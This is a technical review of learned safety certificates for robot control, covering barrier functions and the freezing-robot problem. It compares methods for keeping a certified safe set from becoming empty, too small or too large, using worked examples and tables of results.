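Robots that stop because nothing looks safe are an older problem in motion planning. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition of the freezing robot problem: once the surroundings are complex enough, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how planners can cause this by predicting too wide a range of movements for each pedestrian, so that together the ranges block every route. Even perfect prediction of each person's path does not solve the problem if the planner does not model how people and robots make way for each other.

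According to *Frozone* (2020), a frozen robot may also oscillate indefinitely. The paper's method predicts where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers it around that zone, in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* counts a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection as the same kind of failure as a complete stop, which is only the extreme case. It cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55. A test that detects only complete stops would miss the slowdown.

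A planner freezes because no movement is acceptable under its model. Training a controller and its certificate together can produce a policy that stays still even in an empty room, where every movement is safe, so better predictions would not help.

### Staying close to a nominal controller

The simplest remedy adds a penalty for differing from a nominal controller that already pursues the task:

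w‖π(x) − u_nom(x)‖².

Dawson and colleagues gave this term a weight of only w = 10⁻⁵ to prioritize the certificate's conditions during training. Even so, among policies that satisfy the barrier condition, the term gives the lowest loss to the one closest to the nominal controller.

The robot approaching a wall in the earlier example, with h = p and c = 1, now has a nominal speed of 1 m/s. Within 1 metre of the wall, the barrier condition allows a speed of at most p. At each distance in this range, the loss for speed s is [s − p]₊ + w(1 − s)². For any positive w up to 0.5, the minimum is at s = p, so the robot drives at the highest speed the condition allows. With w = 2, the minimum near the wall is at s = 0.75, and the robot hits the wall at 0.75 m/s.

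A weight that is too small can instead leave the robot slow. With w = 10⁻⁵, the gradient that speeds up a stationary robot is 0.00002, while the gradient that slows down one that violates the conditions is 1. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, a robot that early training has brought to a halt needs about 350,000 training steps to recover half of its nominal speed. Optimizers that rescale gradients can shorten this considerably, but the robot may still be slow if training stops as soon as the conditions hold. This matters less in the method by Dawson and colleagues, because the filter computes the actual commands and the learned policy serves mainly to show that the filter has a solution.

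The penalty also inherits the faults of the nominal controller. Suppose that controller heads straight for the goal and an obstacle stands in the way. At the boundary of the certified set, only velocities that do not point into the obstacle are allowed. If the nominal velocity points directly into it, the closest allowed velocity is zero, so the penalty is smaller for standing still than for driving around the obstacle.

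Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, found such stalls in GCBF+, a method that trains a policy for robot teams to imitate a safety-filtered nominal controller. They tested it with four robots and four obstacles in a 2-by-2-metre area. In two of the three cases they show, one robot got stuck, and in the third a robot hit an obstacle. They blame the fixed nominal controller, which ignores safety, and a filter that looks only one step ahead. Even without any training, a filter can cause such stalls at run time because it minimizes only the immediate change to the command.

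For some tasks, no good nominal controller exists. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of robots with unknown equations of motion and replaces the nominal controller with a direct measure of task performance.

### Rewarding the task

Their method, DGPPO, uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error to minimize a cost function for the task. For each policy, it learns a barrier function that predicts the smallest safety margin the robots will have if they keep following that policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this function is a valid certificate for any policy. If the policy keeps the robots still among fixed obstacles, the function equals their current safety margin and certifies all the free space. The incentive to move therefore has to come from the task's cost function.

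Training reduces the task cost at sampled states where the policy satisfies the barrier condition, and reduces only the violation at states where the policy violates it. The weight on violations starts at 1 and doubles after 50% of training and again after 75%, so that the robots explore first and become more careful later.

Zhang and colleagues compared DGPPO with other methods in seven simulated environments with three robots each. They trained every method with three random seeds and tested each trained controller from 32 starting conditions. DGPPO had the lowest task cost among the methods with a safety rate near 100%, and it used the same settings in every environment. The competing methods added a weighted penalty for violations to the cost, and the weight determined whether they favored safety or performance.

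The slope of α also mattered. With a slope of zero, the predicted margin is not allowed to shrink, and the robots became conservative and performed the task poorly. This is consistent with Ames and colleagues' objection to certificates that are not allowed to decrease. Slopes between 0 and 1 gave similar results, while a slope of 1.2, which breaks an assumption of the safety proof, made the policy unsafe.

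*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) shows the danger of a badly chosen safety weight. In one simulated task, three robots had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. With low weights, the competing methods left one robot behind. With high weights, the robots stayed safe but would, in the paper's words, "forget the goal entirely".

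Letting training adjust the weight may not avoid this problem. The Lagrangian method raises the weight in proportion to the violations. If no violations are allowed, the measured violation is never negative, so the weight can rise but never fall. The same mistake then incurs a larger penalty late in training than early on, and the large gradients make training unstable. In the official code of one such method, the weight changed so slowly that its initial value largely determined the outcome.

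The epigraph form in the paper's title avoids a fixed weight. During training, the policy receives a cost budget z and minimizes the larger of two quantities, the worst future violation and the task cost minus z. Training therefore works only on safety when z is large and shifts to the task when z is small. At run time, each robot picks the smallest budget that it predicts to be safe. In the corridor simulation, 97.9% of robots stayed safe, and three small drones completed the corridor task in all 16 hardware trials. However, if the predictions are too pessimistic, the robot will pick a budget so large that doing nothing becomes acceptable again.

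A controller can be more cautious with little loss in task performance. In another simulated task, requiring a larger predicted margin raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% and the mean task cost from 0.102 to 0.127.

Even when the task is rewarded, a robot can learn to stand still because its early attempts go badly. Suppose crossing a room earns 1 point and a collision loses 5. A beginner that collides in half of its attempts averages −2, while standing still earns 0. With practice, the collision rate might fall to 1% and the average rise to 0.94, but a robot that stands still doesn't get that practice. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They explain that heavy penalties for early violations keep the agent away from risky regions where the reward is high. They gave the policy a learned description of how safe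 each state is, which improved task performance and reduced violations during training.

Results from *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that navigate by vision, fit the same explanation. When the rules allowed no violations, two standard methods, PPOCost and PPOLag, became overly cautious and earned rewards near zero, except in one task where PPOLag learned to reach the bottom of a cave without falling. *HASARD* suggests starting training with an allowance for violations and gradually reducing it to zero.

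Methods that learn unknown safety rules from demonstrations show a similar loss of performance. In one task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two earlier methods had 91% fewer violations than a baseline but earned only 14% and 20% of its reward. The proposed method, SafeQIL, was about as safe and earned 46%. In another task, a third method matched SafeQIL on violations, but its reward was −9.05, compared with −0.62 for SafeQIL.

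Low reward does not prove that a robot stood still. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that the reward in the goal tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tests, depends on movement relative to the goal and can be negative if the robot moves far away. A motionless robot would score about zero. These experiments are good evidence that robots failed their tasks after safety training, but only a record of their movements can show whether they failed because they stood still.

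### Requiring progress toward a goal

Researchers can build progress into the training conditions instead of rewarding the task separately. After their car settled away from its path, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty wherever the state changed too slowly, except within a small distance of the target, and another for movement at the target. After retraining, the car settled close to the path. Excluding a smaller area around the target made it settle faster but overshoot more. The penalty for slow change does not require movement in any particular direction, so a car that weaves from side to side forever could satisfy it. The solver's proof covers only the barrier conditions, so the evidence that the car converges to the path comes only from simulations.

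A reach-avoid certificate requires movement in the right direction. Dawson and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V whose resting state is the goal, and they also require V to be at most c at safe states and above c at failure states. The certified set is where V ≤ c, so h = c − V. Everywhere except at the goal, V must satisfy

dV/dt ≤ −λV

for some positive λ. A motionless robot away from the goal has dV/dt = 0, which violates the condition by λV. Standing still therefore has a positive loss everywhere except at the goal.

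A valid reach-avoid certificate can still permit a uselessly slow robot, because the minimum speed it requires depends on λ. If V is the squared distance to the goal, a robot at distance d has to approach at λd/2 or faster. From 2 metres away, that minimum is 1 m/s with λ = 1, but only 1 mm/s with λ = 0.001. With the smaller λ, the robot may take 23 minutes to cover half the distance.

Systems with random disturbances need a probabilistic version of the certificate. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) learns such a certificate together with a policy, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) does so for continuous-time systems. In the standard construction, V is never negative, starts at no more than 1, is at least β at the failure states, and falls on average until the system reaches the goal. The probability that V ever rises to β is then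 at most 1/β, so the system reaches the goal without failing with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 99% for β = 100. A policy that stands still away from the goal cannot have such a certificate.

The definition of the task can bring the problem back. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) defines a reach-while-avoid task as one in which the system must reach the goal at some time and avoid the failure states at all times. This definition sets no deadline for reaching the goal. If the goal region is so large that it contains the starting states, a robot that never moves meets the requirement to reach it.

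Reach-avoid certificates can also exclude safe states. A robot in a closed courtyard can stay safe forever, but if the goal lies outside, no reach-avoid certificate can cover the courtyard.

If a robot that can stop instantly moves in a plane with one round obstacle, no continuous controller (one whose command never jumps as the position changes) can bring it to the goal from every free position. If one could, copies of the robot starting in a closed ring around the obstacle would all reach the goal, and the ring would shrink to a single point without tearing or crossing the obstacle, which is impossible. For a simple obstacle, the starting positions that fail may lie on a line behind it, which random samples will miss, but robots that start close to that line can still lose a lot of time.

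Wang and colleagues combine a progress condition with a separate barrier function. They train three networks together: a value function V that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal, a barrier function h, and a policy. The policy learns to imitate a command with two parts. The first moves the robot in the direction that reduces V, and the second in the direction that raises h. The second part is zero when the first satisfies the barrier condition alone, and otherwise it is just large enough for the two together to satisfy it.

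They prove that this command keeps every robot safe and brings it to its goal under certain assumptions, including that the optimal value function is smooth. These assumptions cannot all hold for the robot and the round obstacle above. If V depends only on the distance to the goal and the goal lies directly behind the obstacle, the two parts of the command point in opposite directions, and the robot slows to a stop at the edge of the certified set.

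The method still did better than GCBF+ in tests. All robots reached their goals without a collision in the three cases where robots using GCBF+ had stalled or collided. Wang and colleagues also trained both methods with eight robots and eight obstacles, then tested them with 256 and 1,024 robots among increasing numbers of obstacles. With their method, more robots avoided every collision and more also reached their goals, and the lead on both measures grew as the obstacles became denser. The method differs from GCBF+ in both its nominal controller and its planning horizon, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the stalls.

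## Adding a term for set size to the loss

Progress conditions make a machine move, but they do not make its certified set large. A volume term in the loss rewards size directly and does not need states labeled as safe. However, it rewards adding an unsafe state as much as adding a safe one, so it is hard to stop the set from growing to include unsafe states.

### Anchoring one safe state

In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan start from a safety margin s(x), which is negative at failure states and at least zero everywhere else. They subtract a square from it:

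h(x) = s(x) − (n(x) − n(x_e))².

Here n is a neural network and x_e is one state that the user knows to be safe. For the vehicle, x_e could be standing still two metres from the wall. At x_e the two network outputs cancel, so h(x_e) = s(x_e) for any network weights, and the certified set always contains x_e. Since a square is never negative, h never exceeds s, so the set contains no failure states. The network can only remove states from the failure-free region, so the loss needs neither a penalty at failure states nor safe labels.

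Anchoring rules out an empty set but not a tiny one. With n = 1000p, for example, the certified set reaches only 1.4 millimetres to either side of the two-metre mark.

For the vehicle, s = p, and its rate of change v does not involve the acceleration, so the formula needs an extra term. Liu and colleagues add v with a trained coefficient c. The function becomes h = p + cv − (n(x) − n(x_e))², and the certified set contains the states where both p and h are at least zero. The extra term removes very little space if c is small. Even with a perfect network, a vehicle approaching faster than c metres per second must be able to stop c²/2 metres short of the wall. Training starts with c between 0 and 0.01. This distance is 0.05 millimetres at c = 0.01 and would be half a metre at c = 1.

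If no suitable x_e is available, they suggest replacing the square with a softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. The certified set can then be empty, although they expect the volume term may slowly make it non-empty.

### Searching the boundary for violations

The training loss looks only at the boundary of the certified set. At each boundary state it measures how fast h still falls under the best allowed control:

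L(x) = −max over allowed u of dh/dt.

If L is positive, no allowed control can keep the system in the set. The maximum is easy to compute because dh/dt is linear in u, so the best control lies at a corner of the control limits, such as full braking or full acceleration for the vehicle. A drone with four motors has 16 corners to check.

Violations may occupy a small part of the boundary that random samples would miss, so training alternates between two steps. In the first, a search program called the critic takes 500 boundary states, half new and half left over from the previous round, and moves them along the boundary for 20 gradient steps to increase L. In the second, the learner changes the network to reduce L at the worst states found.

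Using many states at once matters because repairing one violation can create another elsewhere. With a single state per round, training never finished. It took 2.5 hours with 10 states and 1.88 hours with 50 or 100. With 500, it took 11 hours because sampling the boundary is slow.

A small set around x_e can satisfy this loss as well as a large one can. Liu and colleagues therefore add the volume term

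R = Σ 1/(1 + e^(m(x))) over sampled states,

where m(x) is positive inside the certified set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the vehicle, m is the smaller of p and h. Each sampled state adds almost 1 if it lies far outside the set, exactly 0.5 on the boundary, and less inside. The term is a soft count of the excluded states. Its gradient is largest at the boundary, so it mainly pulls in states that lie just outside.

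### What the volume term achieved

The main test used a drone that balances a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four controls. A state counted as a failure if the drone or the pendulum tilted too far. To isolate the effect of the volume term, Liu and colleagues varied its weight and compared certified sets whose losses were within 0.05 of each other.

| Weight of the volume term | Certified share of the domain |
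|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00572% |
| 10 | 0.00836% |
| 50 | 0.0134% |
| 200 | 0.0191% |

The set grew by a factor of 3.3. They estimated the volumes from 2.5 million random states, so the smallest share corresponds to 143 states and the largest to about 478. The difference is far too large to be sampling error. However, the table has only one set per weight, and training with different random seeds might produce different sizes. The shares are tiny partly because even a useful set can fill very little of a ten-dimensional domain.

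The comparison with other methods shows why volume means little unless the certificate is valid. One baseline was a barrier function with a hand-picked formula and parameters tuned by an evolutionary search for the same objective. The other was a predictive controller, which plans a short trajectory at every step and requires it to end in a small set already known to be safe.

| Method | Volume relative to the learned set | Boundary states that some allowed control can hold | Simulated runs that stayed in the set |
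|---|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier function | 1 | 99.00% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 53.87 | 78.68% | 78.7–80.3% |
| Predictive controller | 0.08 | not measured | 99.1–99.5% |

Each range in the last column covers three nominal controllers. The hand-designed set was about 54 times larger than the learned one, but on a fifth of its boundary no allowed control could keep the system inside. It didn't limit how fast the drone or the pendulum could swing back toward upright, and swinging back too fast makes them overshoot and topple. The predictive controller was about as safe as the learned barrier function, but its set was a twelfth of the size. That set is built outward from a small set that the user supplies, so a cautious choice of starting set keeps the whole set small.

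In one two-dimensional slice, the learned set was smaller than the predictive controller's, so Liu and colleagues concluded that their method could have found a larger valid set. They blame the volume term, which pushes the boundary outward only at scattered points and can miss parts of it. On a much simpler problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the learned set reached 95% of the largest possible volume. For the drone, training reached a loss near zero with all five random seeds, and Liu and colleagues reported results from the seed that best combined performance with a large set.

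### A term that never reaches zero

So et al. object that the volume term is positive for every barrier function, including the one with the largest certifiable set. The total loss can therefore still fall as the set grows beyond the largest certifiable one, and the term's weight determines how much validity is traded for size.

In the drone experiment, the term stays far from zero. The safety margin there is (π/4)² minus the sum of the squared tilt angles, so it is at most 0.617. Since m cannot exceed the margin, every sampled state, even one at the centre of the set, adds at least 1/(1 + e^0.617), or 0.35, to R.

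The term also depends on the values of h, not only on the set. Lin and colleagues prove that changing a valid barrier function's values at any finite number of interior states to any positive numbers preserves both the set and the function's validity. Training an unrestricted network could therefore lower the volume term on a fixed sample by raising h inside the set, without certifying any new states. The anchored construction limits this effect because it caps h.

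The braking example shows how much the weight matters, even if the volume term measures size perfectly. The certificate assumes that the vehicle can brake at b m/s², although its real limit is 1. Let F(b) be the certified share of the box, which is 1/2 + √b/3 for b up to 1 and 1 − 1/(6b) above that. Training minimizes

max(0, b − 1)^q − λF(b),

where λ is the weight on volume and q determines how the penalty grows with the excess.

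Below b = 1 there is no penalty and F rises with b, so any positive λ moves the minimum to at least 1. This solves the original problem, that all these certificates had the same loss. Whether the minimum is exactly at 1 depends on q. The slope of F at b = 1 is 1/6. With q = 1, the penalty has a slope of 1 just above b = 1, so the minimum stays at 1 if λ is at most 6 and moves to b = √(λ/6) if λ is larger. With q = 2, the penalty has zero slope at b = 1, so every positive λ puts the minimum above 1, where 12b²(b − 1) = λ.

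The table also gives the speed at which the vehicle hits the wall, 2√(1 − 1/b) m/s, if it starts at the edge of the certified set at 2 m/s and brakes fully.

| Weight λ | Best b, q = 1 | Impact speed (m/s) | Best b, q = 2 | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.008 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.70 | 1.28 |

Small overshoots are worse than they look, because the impact speed grows with the square root of the overshoot. At λ = 0.1 and q = 2, the certified share rises by only 0.14 percentage points, but the vehicle can hit the wall at 0.18 m/s.

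Both values of q occur in practice. The worst violation on the boundary is proportional to 1 − 1/b, so for a small excess it grows linearly, as with q = 1. A loss that averages hinge penalties over the whole certified set grows with the square of the excess (q = 2), as in the earlier example of labels that cover too much. The objection by So and colleagues therefore applies fully to averaged losses. A search for the worst boundary state, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, can tolerate a moderate weight on the size term, at least in this simple family. But for a real system nobody knows the threshold in advance, and an imperfect search weakens the penalty.

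### Steering two losses separately

Cao, Fu and Bayen (2024), in *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints*, keep the anchored construction but replace the weighted sum with two losses, both averaged over sampled points inside the certified set. The feasibility loss measures the violation of the barrier condition under the best allowed control. The volume loss is (n(x) − n(x_e))², the amount that the network subtracts from the safety margin.

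They first tried adding the two losses with fixed weights, but this often failed in one of two ways. Either the volume loss fell to about zero and the set kept dangerous states, or the feasibility loss fell to about zero and the set was far too small.

They explain the difficulty using a Pareto front. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution lowers one loss without raising the other, and the front is the set of loss pairs that such solutions reach. They want the solution with the lowest volume loss among those with zero feasibility loss. Minimizing a weighted sum of the losses can reach only the convex parts of the front. If the front is concave, a small change in the weights can make the minimum jump from one end to the other.

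This could explain why some sets keep dangerous states, but not why others are too small. A valid set with an unnecessarily large volume loss is not on the Pareto front, because another valid set has a lower volume loss. Training must have stopped early or settled in a local minimum.

Their algorithm chooses each training step so that both losses fall. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses. The algorithm finds the shortest vector of the form λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves in the opposite direction. It recomputes this λ at every step, and this λ is not the weight in the braking example. Suppose g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Equal weights give the direction −(2, 1), which lowers the first loss but raises the second. The shortest combination has λ = 5/17 and gives the direction −(3/17, 12/17), which lowers both losses at the same rate. If no direction lowers both,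 the step is zero.

A band keeps training away from the two extreme outcomes. Its edges are the lines

volume loss = β × feasibility loss + ε,

with the same positive β but a lower and an upper value of ε. When the feasibility loss reaches zero inside the band, the volume loss must lie between the two values of ε. Above the band, the algorithm lowers the feasibility loss and the distance from the upper edge. Below it, where the set keeps too much for the violations it has, the algorithm lowers the feasibility loss and the distance from the lower edge. The two values of ε should enclose the volume loss of the best valid set, which is unknown. Cao and colleagues suggest estimating it with a preliminary run on the weighted sum, the method whose failures the band is meant to prevent.

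Once every sampled state satisfies the barrier condition, the gradient of the feasibility loss is zero. The shortest combination of a zero vector and any other vector is zero, so inside the band the step vanishes, even if the set could still grow. The algorithm therefore also subtracts the gradient of the volume loss at every step, multiplied by a small fixed weight γ. Cao and colleagues introduce this term to avoid poor stopping points and speed up training. When the set is already valid at all the samples, only this term makes it grow, and the term keeps pushing for growth after the set has reached its largest valid size.

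### A volume loss that may not measure volume

The averages include only points inside the certified set, so the volume loss can stay the same when the size of the set changes. For example, a one-dimensional system with a constant safety margin of 1, the linear network n(x) = kx and x_e = 0 has h = 1 − k²x², and its certified set is the interval from −1/k to 1/k. If the samples are evenly spread, the average of k²x² over this interval is 1/3 for every k, so a set that extends 0.1 to either side of 0 has the same volume loss as one that extends 10.

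Gradient descent still widens the interval because it treats the points currently inside as fixed, and for those points a smaller k lowers the average. The wider interval then takes in new points with larger values of k²x², which always bring the average back to 1/3.

This matters for the band because the algorithm uses the value of the volume loss to choose its step. In this example, a band around 1/3 would accept every width and any other band would reject them all. In practice the value carries some information, because real safety margins vary from state to state and Cao and colleagues draw their samples from a bell curve centred on x_e. With such samples, the loss in the example starts to fall once the interval is wide compared with the bell curve.

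The first test was an inverted pendulum with two state variables, for which a grid computation gave the largest certifiable set for comparison. The Pareto method learned a set that nearly matched this one, and almost all the states in the learned set were safe. The set learned with the weighted sum contained many states from which the pendulum could not recover.

The second test used a drone with twelve state variables near a rectangular obstacle. The weighted-sum set, oversized in the first test, was undersized here, with only 14% of the volume of the Pareto method's set. In the slice where the drone hovers motionless, every position outside the obstacle is safe. The Pareto method certified much of this area, while the weighted sum certified only a small patch.

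There is little evidence, however, that the larger set is valid. Cao and colleagues show a simulated flight that hits an obstacle without the safety filter and avoids it with the filter, but they do not report how many states in the twelve-dimensional set violate the barrier condition. The hand-designed set in the earlier drone experiment was also much larger than the set it was compared with, but a fifth of its boundary was unsafe.

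Training the method took about 20 minutes with samples from the bell curve and about five hours with boundary samples. The weighted sum had nearly the same training times, so the speedup comes from the sampling, not the Pareto steps.

### Making validity a constraint

A weight is unnecessary if training may enlarge the set only while the set remains valid. Manda and colleagues pose the problem this way, as do Lin and colleagues, who allow any measure suited to the task in place of volume. A positive volume term does no harm under this constraint, because a gain in volume cannot offset a violation.

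Strong and colleagues do this in two stages for functions that are linear on each small simplex. They first let the barrier condition fail by some amount at each vertex and minimize the total of these amounts. Once the total is zero, they fix it there and minimize

Σ max(0, −h) over all vertices,

which raises h at the uncertified vertices. Each step starts from a valid function and keeps it valid, so the sum can only fall or stay the same. It need not reach the best possible value, because the problem is not convex and the procedure may stop at a local minimum. The sum also weights an uncertified vertex by how negative h is there, not by how much volume it would add. In a two-dimensional linear system with a control input, the resulting set came close to the largest certifiable one.

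For systems whose controller is already fixed, Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, reduce the search to a linear program. The equations of motion and h are both linear on each cell of a partition, so the barrier condition, a hard constraint, only needs to be checked at the corners of the cells. The program minimizes the total slack, which is the amount by which h misses its target values. At interior corners, slack measures how far h falls below a small positive value, so minimizing it rewards a larger set. On the outer edge of the domain, slack measures how far h exceeds a small negative value, since h must be negative there to keep the set inside the domain.

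The result is valid only if all the slack on the outer edge is zero. The two kinds of slack trade off against each other, as size and validity do in a weighted sum, but here a loss of validity can be detected by checking the solution for nonzero edge slack. If any remains, the algorithm divides the cells further and solves the program again.

Hand-weighted losses are still used alongside these methods. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) trains its candidates on a weighted sum of four terms, one of which raises h at states labelled safe, and describes this part of the work as "somewhat heuristic". Training first separates states labelled safe from those labelled unsafe, then adds the barrier condition in a second phase. The method's main contribution is the proof step after training, which can reject an invalid set.

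*Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) addresses a different loss of volume. When a system has N separate safety margins, the smallest must stay at or above zero, but the minimum of several functions is generally not differentiable. The method replaces the minimum with a smooth function that is never higher and at most (log N)/τ lower, for a user-chosen τ. With ten margins and τ = 100, the difference is at most 0.023. The region where the smooth function is at or above zero therefore lies inside the exact region and approaches it as τ grows, without a volume term. However, it can still contain states from which failure is unavoidable.

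### Convex methods for the largest set

Control theorists were maximizing invariant sets before they trained neural networks to represent them. Much of this work uses systems whose equations are polynomials and relies on the fact that a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. Checking whether a polynomial has this form is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one and standard solvers can find it. Solvers can therefore enforce the barrier condition at every state, not just at sampled ones.

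*Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (Wang, Han and Egerstedt, 2018) looks for the largest set from which a system returns to rest without becoming unsafe. The algorithm starts with h = c − V, where V is a given Lyapunov function and V ≤ c is the largest such region in which V decreases. It then alternates between two convex problems. The first fixes h and finds the auxiliary polynomials that prove it valid with the widest margin. The second fixes those polynomials and changes h to enlarge the set. Because the starting h is a valid solution, the best certificate's set is at least as large as the Lyapunov region.

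The volume of the set is not a convex function of h and usually has no explicit formula. Wang, Han and Egerstedt therefore write h with a symmetric matrix Q of coefficients and maximize the trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries. However, a larger set can have a smaller trace. For h = 1 − x²/a² − y²/b², the trace is 1 − 1/a² − 1/b². A circle with a = b = 1 has a trace of −1, while an ellipse with a = 0.5 and b = 10 has five times the area but a trace of only −3.01. Like the volume losses for neural networks, the trace is a substitute for size, but here using a substitute can only reduce the set's volume and cannot make the certificate invalid.

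Posing the problem differently makes it possible to maximize volume directly. In *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems*, Korda, Henrion and Jones (2013) distribute mass over starting states with a density of at most 1, placing it only at states from which some allowed control keeps the system within its limits forever. The greatest possible total mass equals the volume of the largest certifiable set, because the total is greatest when the density is 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere.

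To express the condition on the controls, the method adds a second distribution, which records how much time the trajectories spend at each combination of state and control, with later times counting less. A linear equation relates this distribution to the starting distribution, so the problem is a linear program with infinitely many variables. The program needs neither a weight nor a starting guess.

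A computer solves a sequence of finite approximations with polynomials of increasing degree. Each yields a polynomial v whose rate of change is at most βv under every allowed control, for a fixed positive β. If v starts negative, its magnitude must grow at least as fast as e^(βt). This cannot happen within a bounded region, so the system must leave. States with v < 0 therefore cannot be kept safe, and the remaining states contain the largest certifiable set. As the degree rises, the volume of the remaining states outside that set shrinks to zero.

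These sets approach the largest one from the outside, so they are generally not invariant and cannot serve as certificates. Korda and colleagues call this a possible drawback but point out that an outer set bounds what any controller can achieve. For example, if a learned certificate covers 60% of a region and the outer set covers 65%, any other valid certificate can cover at most five percentage points more.

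The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of variables. With polynomials of degree 8, the largest matrix in the problem has 35 rows for the vehicle, which has two state variables and one control, and 4,845 rows for a drone with twelve state variables and four controls.

*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest set from inside and outside with unions of boxes. It handles systems whose equations combine a known model with a neural network that corrects it. The method tests a finite number of representative controls in each box instead of infinitely many, and much of the work can run in parallel. The inner union is a valid set, and it misses at most the volume between the two unions. Dividing every state variable into ten intervals gives 100 boxes for the two-variable vehicle but a trillion for the twelve-variable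 drone.

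## Training toward the equation of the largest safe set

Rewarding the set's size requires a limit on its growth, such as a weight, a band or a constraint. Researchers can instead train the network to solve an equation whose solution gives the largest certifiable set. The equation comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure. The exact problem rules out both empty and oversized sets, but simplified versions of it and training on finitely many samples can still produce them.

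### The value function

As before, s(x) is the safety margin, which is negative at failure states and at least zero everywhere else. Suppose a controller tries to keep the margin as high as possible at its worst moment in the next τ seconds. The value function V is the margin at that worst moment:

V(x, τ) = max over controls of [ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ τ of s(x(t)) ].

If V(x, τ) is at least zero, some control avoids failure for τ seconds. If it is negative, no control does.

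For the vehicle and the wall, s = p and full braking is the best control. If the vehicle is approaching the wall and has time to stop within the horizon τ, then V = p − v²/2. If it is standing still or moving away, V = p. In both cases, V equals the barrier function h = p − max(−v, 0)²/2 from the first section, which certifies the largest possible set.

A horizon that is too short misses some collisions. The vehicle needs two seconds to stop from 2 m/s, so a one-second horizon is not enough. The states with V(x, 1) ≥ 0 fill 85% of the box, but the vehicle can stay safe forever from only 83% of it.

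### An equation with two branches

Over a very short time step, V(x, τ) equals the smaller of two numbers: the current margin, and the best value the system can reach by the end of the step, with slightly less time remaining. As the step shrinks to zero, this rule becomes

min{ s(x) − V, max over u of ∇V · (f(x) + g(x)u) − ∂V/∂τ } = 0,

with the starting condition V(x, 0) = s(x). The expression s − V is the margin branch, and the other is the motion branch. Neither may be negative, and at every state at least one must be exactly zero, or tight.

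If the vehicle is 1 metre from the wall and moving away, the worst moment is now, so V equals the current margin of 1 and the margin branch is tight. If it is approaching at 1 m/s, the worst moment comes when it stops, half a metre from the wall. V stays at 0.5 throughout the braking, so the motion branch is tight.

To get a barrier function, researchers modify the problem in two ways. They multiply the margin t seconds ahead by e^(γt), which never changes its sign and so leaves the set of safe states the same. They also extend the horizon until the value stops changing with τ. If it settles to a function h, the result is the steady-state equation

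min{ s(x) − h, max over u of ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) + γh } = 0.

The motion branch is now the barrier condition with α(h) = γh.

### Why one branch has to be tight

Suppose a function h satisfies only the two inequalities, so that neither branch is negative anywhere. A controller that obeys the barrier condition from a state x keeps h at or above h(x)e^(−γt) at time t. Since s is never below h, the weighted margin e^(γt)s never falls below h(x). The value function at x is the highest minimum of the weighted margin that any controller can achieve from x, so it is at least h(x). The set that h certifies therefore lies inside the largest safe set.

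The inequalities alone still permit many functions that lie further below. The certificates that assume a braking strength of b m/s² show what tightness adds. The table evaluates both branches with γ = 0 for a vehicle approaching the wall at 1 m/s, at any distance.

| Assumed braking b (m/s²) | Margin branch | Motion branch | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
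| 1 (the real limit) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first three certificates satisfy both inequalities, so a validity loss does not distinguish between them. Only b = 1 makes the smaller branch, called the residual, zero. A loss that squares the residual penalizes certificates that are too conservative as well as those that are too optimistic.

### Training on the residual

Manda and colleagues train a network on the steady-state equation. They first combine all the obstacles into one smooth margin s, whose failure-free region lies slightly inside the true one. The barrier function is

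h(x) = s(x) − δ(x),

where δ is a neural network that ends in a softplus, so its output is always positive. As in the anchored construction, this keeps failure states out of the certified set, so training can take all its samples from the failure-free region.

The loss at each sample is the squared residual plus λ times the squared violation of the barrier condition. The residual already includes such violations, but the extra term gives them more weight. This is called physics-informed training because the network learns from an equation instead of labelled examples.

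Before training, Manda and colleagues set the weights of the network's last layer to zero. The softplus then outputs the same small number everywhere, (log 2)/β, where β controls how sharply the softplus curve bends. The certified set starts as nearly the whole failure-free region, and training removes states from it.

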